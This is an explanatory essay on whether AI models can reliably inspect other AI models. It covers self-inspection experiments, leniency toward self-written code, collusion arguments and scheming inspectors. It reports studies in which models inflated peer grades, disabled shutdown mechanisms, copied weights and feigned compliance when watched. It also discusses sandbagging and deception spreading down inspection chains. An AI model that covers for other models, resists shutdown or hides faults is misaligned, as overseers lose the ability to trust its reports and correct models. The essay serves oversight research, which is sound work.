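| A more capable outside model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| An activation oracle | 0.796 |
| The original assistant, asked directly | 0.776 |
| Two larger outside models with the observer's training data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The last row suggests that the observer did well partly because it shared the assistant's weights, not only because of its training data. Its advantage disappeared when it had to reason first and then state a probability. It scored 0.823, and the outside model scored 0.822. The researchers think this happened mainly because a stated probability carries less information than the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer.

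The experiment used one subject model, and the test for cheating had only 40 cases. None of the tests used a model that had learnt a hidden goal through further training. The observer wasn't amplified, since no person divided the questions among many copies of it. The results therefore support using a model to inspect itself for ordinary misbehaviour, but they don't show that it could catch a deceptive version of itself.

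Training the observer also changed the assistant. When the researchers put their questions directly to the assistant, it scored 0.892, up from 0.776 before the training. The improvement was welcome, but it shows that the two roles aren't independent, and a misaligned assistant might also affect the observer. The researchers therefore recommend against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, which could learn to evade the observer. Relaxed adversarial training would use an overseer's reports this way.

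The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is working on a related plan that replaces the amplified overseer with an algorithm that would estimate the chance of catastrophic failure from the model's weights. Training would then reduce that estimate. The algorithm must not assume that a model's untested behaviour resembles its tested behaviour. For a simple kind of network with random inputs, ARC can already estimate the average output more efficiently than by running the network on sample inputs, at least for typical weights. It hasn't worked out how to account for the structure that training adds to a network, and it has only begun to consider real-world inputs.

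ARC's plan also includes watching the model throughout training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one reading its code could learn more in a reasonable time than its inputs and outputs show. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, inspecting the finished model would be hopeless. But an inspector who recorded each new piece of structure as it formed might not have to unscramble it later. This is a stronger argument for Hubinger's side of the exchange with Barnett, because it applies even if the inspector is much more capable than the model.

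Christiano, who has returned to ARC as executive director, thinks neural networks very probably have good explanations, but that finding them is more likely than not to be much harder than training the networks. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He considers ARC's plan quite similar to attempts to build interpretability tools strong enough to train against, but significantly more likely to succeed.

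## When the AI inspector is biased, misaligned or colluding

An overseer built from copies of the model it inspects is only as honest as those copies, which is the recursion problem. Other AI inspectors can also reach a wrong verdict, and not always through dishonesty. Suppose an AI inspector reads a program that another model wrote. The program contains a backdoor, but the inspector reports that it is acceptable. There are three likely explanations:

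- *A shared blind spot.* The inspector doesn't recognise the backdoor, perhaps because it learnt programming from the same text as the model that wrote it.
- *Leniency without intent.* The inspector would recognise the backdoor in another setting, but something about this one makes its judgement too kind.
- *Deliberate covering, or collusion.* The inspector recognises the backdoor and reports the program as acceptable anyway.

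The developers see the same report whether the inspector is biased, misaligned or colluding, but each problem would need a different fix. For example, teaching the inspector more about backdoors could correct a blind spot, but it wouldn't stop collusion.

Developers can partly tell leniency, collusion and blind spots apart by changing one thing at a time. If the inspector objects when it sees the program in a new conversation, its first verdict was probably lenient. If it objects only after the developers promise not to delete the model that wrote the program, it was probably covering for that model. If nothing changes the verdict, a blind spot is more likely, although a careful colluder would also stick to its verdict.

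In the test with planted saboteurs, the auditing agent flagged sabotage in individual transcripts but didn't identify two of the three saboteurs in its summaries. A few damning transcripts had probably got lost among many ordinary ones, but the omission could easily be mistaken for an attempt to cover for the saboteurs.

### Shared blind spots

Models trained on similar data can miss the same things. An inspector can even acquire a blind spot from the model it inspects. The activation oracles, for example, became worse at finding the word they had trained on.

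*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that language models grading answers prefer text they find predictable, including their own writing, and favour the output of models with a similar design. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, but another study the paper cites found that this preference harms grading most when the model itself is wrong. A model that has misunderstood a problem is therefore a poor judge of an answer based on the same misunderstanding.

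People can also share a blind spot with an AI inspector. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that having AI agents do much of the research on making AI safe could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Much of this research consists of what they call fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People can't correct an agent's errors on these tasks if they make the same errors.

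Bowkis and colleagues add that someone could combine correct results into an overconfident conclusion. For example, if five tests each catch 80% of dangerous models and fail independently, a dangerous model passes all five with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But if all five rely on the model's written reasoning, they may miss the same models, and the true figure could be as high as 20%. The estimate would then be too low by a factor of more than 600, even though every test result was accurate.

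### Leniency without intent

Khullar and colleagues tested whether language models judge an action more kindly when it appears to be their own. They asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate actions for correctness or risk, and presented the actions in three ways:

- *As a user's material.* The action appears in a message from the user, in a new conversation.
- *As the model's earlier reply.* The action appears in the model's previous turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
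- *In the same reply.* The model takes the action and rates it straight away.

They used four main datasets. The first consists of fixes to real software, which tests can check. In the second, comments hidden in the code had led the model to write insecure code. The third has 200 situations that a computer-using assistant might face, half involving phishing or scam emails. In the fourth, an assistant facing replacement handles a company's email and can leak confidential documents.

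When the software repairs came from the user, the models rated a working repair higher than a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the repair was in the model's previous turn and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in the same reply. The models mainly raised their ratings of faulty repairs, which are the ones a reviewer needs to catch.

The effect on decisions could be large. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code when the code appeared to be its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 when the leak came from the user, and at 0 when it appeared to be the model's own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more room to reason didn't consistently help.

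The large shifts in ratings came from the structure of the conversation rather than from naming the author, and they were strongest when the model had really produced the action. When Khullar and colleagues kept the code in the user's message and told the model that it or another model had written the code, the average rating typically changed by no more than half a point out of ten. When one model rated another's repairs, it separated good from bad 99% of the time, even if the conversation presented the repairs as the rater's own.

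A developer who tests a monitor only on stock examples can therefore miss the problem. Suppose the developer blocks any code that the monitor rates below 5 out of 10. In testing, the monitor gives a faulty program written by another model a 3, and the developer is satisfied. In use, the monitor gives a 6 to a similar program it has just written and lets it through.

The bias wasn't universal. On a set of essays the models hadn't written, seven of the ten models were harsher on average when the conversation presented the essay as their own. The tasks were also simple, and Khullar and colleagues had few natural cases of models doing something extremely harmful. Nobody knows how strong the effect would be after hours of work on a real project.

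For model inspection, the bias matters most when a model checks its own work within the same conversation. Developers may be tempted to do this because it takes little extra computation, as the model has already processed everything it needs to judge. An auditing agent that reads another model's transcripts in a new conversation should mostly avoid the problem. Khullar and colleagues describe the lenient verdicts as collusion-like. They conclude that such verdicts may not be decisive evidence that a model is scheming, and that they can occur even when scheming has been ruled out.

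### Deliberate covering

Evidence of intent has to come from an inspector that recognises a problem and has a reason to hide it. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues put eight models in this position: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and three Chinese models with downloadable weights (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7).

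Each model acted as a critic at OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, on tasks that affected another AI agent. The critic learnt from company files or a memory summary how well it had worked with that agent before. Nobody asked it to protect the agent, but doing the task faithfully would lead to the agent's shutdown. In one task, the critic summarised a year of steady financial losses and gave the agent responsible a grade from A to C, where a C meant shutdown. In another, it scored 20 of the agent's answers, which the researchers chose so that an honest score would fall below the threshold for avoiding shutdown. Other tasks gave the critic a chance to disable the shutdown mechanism or save the agent's weights from deletion.

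All the models sometimes protected the other agent. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the agent, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied the agent's weights elsewhere in up to 97%. These rates don't include inflated evaluations, which are harder to measure because a model may give a wrong grade by mistake, so researchers have to compare its grades with a baseline.

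The models' written reasoning suggests that at least some of the inflation was deliberate. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash weighed honest scoring against protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, and noted that this would lift the agent above the threshold. Some models inflated the scores only when they thought nobody was watching. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical. An open refusal leaves the developers without an evaluation but doesn't mislead them.

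*Peer preservation in LLMs* independently repeated the main tests on five of the models. It again found that critics tilted their evaluations in favour of other agents, more so when the two had a good history. The direction of the effect was more consistent than its size. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the originals, but Gemini 3 Flash's differed by more than 20. With 50 runs per condition, chance alone can shift a rate near 50% by about 14 points either way. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with its own unchanged set-up, possibly because Google had altered the model since.

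Critics mainly object to the settings. The researchers supplied a fictional company, a record of friendship and a task that led straight to a shutdown, which could prompt a model to play a part in a familiar kind of story. Kahn also reports a March 2026 Google DeepMind finding about earlier experiments in which models schemed to save themselves. The scheming came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal, and it almost vanished without them. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. The team also ran the weight-copying tasks in two software tools that companies use to build agents, which made the software more realistic but not the story, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied the weights frequently.

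In the replication, four models protected a human employee from being fired about as much as they protected an AI agent from shutdown, so the study does not show that AIs are loyal to one another. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, reports that the original researchers had considered both a general aversion to harming others and something like AI solidarity. The results for the human employee favour the first. An inspector with this aversion might still cover for a dangerous model, but developers could perhaps avoid the problem by not telling the inspector what will happen after a bad report.

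Most of the agents at risk in these tests were performing poorly rather than behaving dangerously. The test closest to a safety audit used answers about the colour red as a stand-in for harmful content. A model might be less likely to protect an agent that helps people build weapons.

Training could also change how a model covers for others without making it stop. The replication followed a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. The combined rate of the four kinds of misbehaviour was about 16% at the first stage and 15% at the last. Copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while pretending to comply under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%, so developers who watched only for copying would have thought the training had worked.

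An AI inspector that hides a model's faults may also be able to mislead other AI systems. In 2025, researchers found that language models told to mislabel another model's features could mislead an AI overseer that relied on the labels.

### How deception could pass down a chain

Some plans have each version of a model inspect the next. One reader worried that an earlier version might help a later one hide its goals, and called this a cascade because the failure could spread down the whole chain. Suppose version 10 turns deceptive, and version 9 follows version 10's reasoning, finds that the same reasoning applies to version 9, and reports that version 10 is safe. The developers then use version 10 to inspect version 11.

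Later versions could correct an ordinary mistake in the chain. For example, version 10 might report a fault in itself that version 9 missed. But a deceptive version 10 has no reason to report it, so one failure of this kind can compromise every later inspection. If each new version has a 1% chance of starting such a failure, the chance of at least one in 50 versions is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

The weak point in this argument is the step from understanding the reasoning to acting on it. A detective can follow a burglar's plan without wanting to join in. Version 9 would act on the reasoning only if it already had goals that deception would serve, which is why Hubinger replied that it must have been unsafe before it read anything. On this view, the developers trusted version 9 too easily and should have tested how it reacts to such reasoning before making it an inspector.

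The peer-preservation results make a false report from version 9 somewhat more plausible, because they show that models can cover for another AI without being told to. But those models were responding to a past relationship and a coming shutdown, not to another model's reasoning. A chain of deception would require models to be persuaded by such reasoning, or every version to have had the same hidden goal from the start.

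One defender of such chains argues that no step needs to be very large, because more capable AI systems also put more work into oversight. The chain could then start from a system that people trust with research tasks lasting about a year. The defender agrees that this depends mostly on whether the first AIs with roughly human abilities will scheme. A critic compares the plan to computer security, where some people keep repairing a system while others add features that introduce new weaknesses.

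### Whether collusion is avoidable

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks that safety researchers have given up on using AIs to check each other too soon. Many of them assume that very capable AIs would always collude. In 2022 he argued that this depends on how people arrange the AIs, and he set out conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
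|---|---|
| Few AIs have to take part | Many AIs have to take part |
| It works even if some of them don't join | A single defector ruins it |
| They have similar histories and goals | They have different histories and opposed goals |
| They can communicate freely | They can communicate only through a few limited channels |
| They deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do | Each makes a single decision and sees little |
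| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their situation |

Drexler considers the conditions on the right good engineering as well. A developer who wants reliable answers will use several competing systems, have different critics attack the results, and give each system only the information its task requires. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he restates the argument and proposes that people choose between plans with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems, so that no single AI has to be trustworthy.

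Suppose ten inspectors have all noticed a fault and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With 20 inspectors, it is about 1%. But if the inspectors are copies that always make the same decision, the chance that they all stay silent is 80%, however many there are.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of plans like this, replied that 20 AIs much smarter than people would notice that they could all do better by cooperating. He argued that they could predict each other's choices well enough to cooperate safely, but people couldn't predict them well enough to join them. He thought it hubristic to expect people to design incentives that much smarter systems couldn't get around.

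The readers who took up the argument disagreed about how opposed the AIs' goals would have to be. Suppose two AIs each want control of the future, value it at 1, and value every other outcome at 0. If they stay honest, people remain in charge and each gets 0. If they collude against people and then toss a coin for control, each gets 0.5 on average, so they prefer to collude. The incentive disappears if each AI also counts the other's victory as a loss of 1, because the coin toss is then worth

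0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

Preventing collusion in this example would therefore require AIs with exactly opposite goals, not just ordinary rivals, and Yudkowsky doubts that developers know how to instil goals so precisely. Another reader answered that an AI whose goals partly match those of humans might side with humans instead, which would break up the coalition.

Drexler replied that he had only claimed that *some* arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails doesn't refute him. This is logically valid, but it doesn't tell a developer which arrangement to use. One reader pointed out that copies of a model may well collude, and that language models share a lot of knowledge because they were trained on much of the same text. Drexler answered that all copies should be treated as a single source of information. Another reader found him convincing about large, carefully designed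 groups, but thought two superintelligent AIs debating each other would almost certainly collude.

Drexler's case that collusion isn't inevitable is the stronger one, at least for AIs that can't reliably predict one another. But his conditions take work to arrange, and current practice often doesn't meet them. For example, Anthropic uses Claude models to help judge newly trained Claude models, so the inspector and the subject have similar histories. Very capable AIs could also collude without any outward sign, in which case even a diverse group of inspectors would need interpretability tools to check its members.

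### Using work from an AI that may be scheming

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith considers how people could use AIs for safety research when some of them may be scheming (pretending to cooperate while seeking power). He distinguishes two ways to evaluate this research. People can examine the output, for instance by rerunning a prompt flagged by an auditing agent as making a model lie. They can also examine the process that produced the output, by studying the agent's internals and its behavior in other audits.

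People usually judge work both by checking it and by considering the intentions of whoever did it. A researcher who can't check every step of a colleague's work may still know that the colleague is honestly trying to get it right. Evidence about intentions is unreliable with a scheming agent, because the agent can behave well whenever people are studying it, and a sufficiently capable one might also be able to disguise its internal states. The checks on its output then have to be good enough on their own.

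How good those checks are depends on the kind of work being checked. Carlsmith is most optimistic about work with a clear numerical measure of success. He is also fairly optimistic about ordinary experimental science, since people can test its predictions, and about mathematics. He is most worried about conceptual work, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. An audit can include all of these. Researchers can measure how often a model lies in response to a given prompt, and they can test the predictions of a claim about which circuit causes the lie. But the conclusion that the model is safe to release also depends on an argument about what the tests could have missed.

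If an AI inspector is scheming, the checks on its work have to withstand deliberate sabotage as well as honest error. The inspector may also hold back good work, which Carlsmith calls sandbagging. For example, it could report nine real faults, all of which people confirm, and leave out a tenth. People also can't assume that an agent with an excellent record in biology will be equally helpful in safety research, because a schemer may have a reason to do worse there.

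Carlsmith sees three ways forward. The first AIs able to do this research may not be schemers, and he thought in April 2025 that models at the time very probably weren't. If schemers arise, developers may be able to detect or prevent the scheming. Failing that, developers could still use AIs that might be scheming for work that people can check robustly, as long as they also counter sandbagging and prevent the AIs from doing harm in other ways. He finds this last option frightening, would look for another plan first, and would want developers to use it only until the research lets them rule out scheming.

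Breaking a difficult evaluation into smaller parts, as amplification does, may not be enough to let weaker evaluators do it well. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average crowd workers could judge new research in string theory, even with the work divided among them and AIs debating the important points. Still, he thinks AIs could run many of the experiments needed to find out which oversight methods work. The objection from Bowkis and colleagues applies even if he is right about scheming, because honest agents could make mistakes in these experiments that neither they nor people notice.

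### Remedies for an untrustworthy inspector

Developers can choose a different inspector, use more than one, or test the inspector they have. None of these remedies works equally well against all three failures:

| Remedy | What it assumes | What it can address |
|---|---|---|
| An inspector of different origin | It doesn't share the subject model's gaps or goals | Blind spots and leniency, and some collusion |
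| An older version of the model | The fault began after that version | Collusion |
| Several inspectors | At least one will notice the fault and report it | Blind spots and collusion, if the inspectors differ |
| Planted faults with known answers | Real faults resemble the planted ones, and the inspector can't tell a test from real use | It measures all three failures but cures none of them |

An inspector from another developer will have been trained differently from the model it inspects, although both have probably read much of the same web text. It also avoids most of the self-attribution bias, which is strongest when a model judges its own actions. It is less certain to help against collusion, because if models protect people and AI agents alike, an unrelated inspector might protect the inspected model too. An outside inspector may also know less about the model it inspects. In the introspective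 oversight experiment, an observer that shared the inspected model's weights did much better than larger outside models with the same training data.

An older version of a model is still familiar with much of how the latest version works. If the model acquired a hostile goal last week, a copy from last month doesn't have that goal to protect. But the older version learnt from most of the same data, so it probably has the same blind spots. It may also have the same goal if the goal arose early in training, and it may be too weak to understand the latest version. If each version is checked only by the one before it, a deceptive version could approve a deceptive successor. Developers could guard against this by also having one fixed early version check every later one. If version 10 turns deceptive, it can't change what version 5 reports, though version 5 may no longer be able to detect the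 deception.

The benefit of using several inspectors depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose each of three inspectors misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.8% of faults. If half of each inspector's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, at least 10% of faults go undetected, and adding more inspectors with the same blind spot can't reduce that minimum. More inspectors also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, three independent inspectors will flag about 14% between them. Requiring two inspectors to agree reduces false alarms but loses the protection that Drexler wanted from a single honest defector.

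Developers can plant faults to measure how often an inspector fails, but only under the conditions of the test. To detect leniency, they have to plant faults in the inspector's own work and ask for a verdict in the same kind of conversation it would have in real use. To find blind spots, they need many kinds of fault, including some that the inspector's training didn't cover.

Collusion is the hardest to measure, because an inspector that recognises a test can report honestly until the test is over. Suppose an inspector hides half of all real faults, but recognises 90% of planted faults as tests and reports all of those. It would hide only 5% of the planted faults, so developers who relied on that figure would underestimate its real failure rate by a factor of ten.
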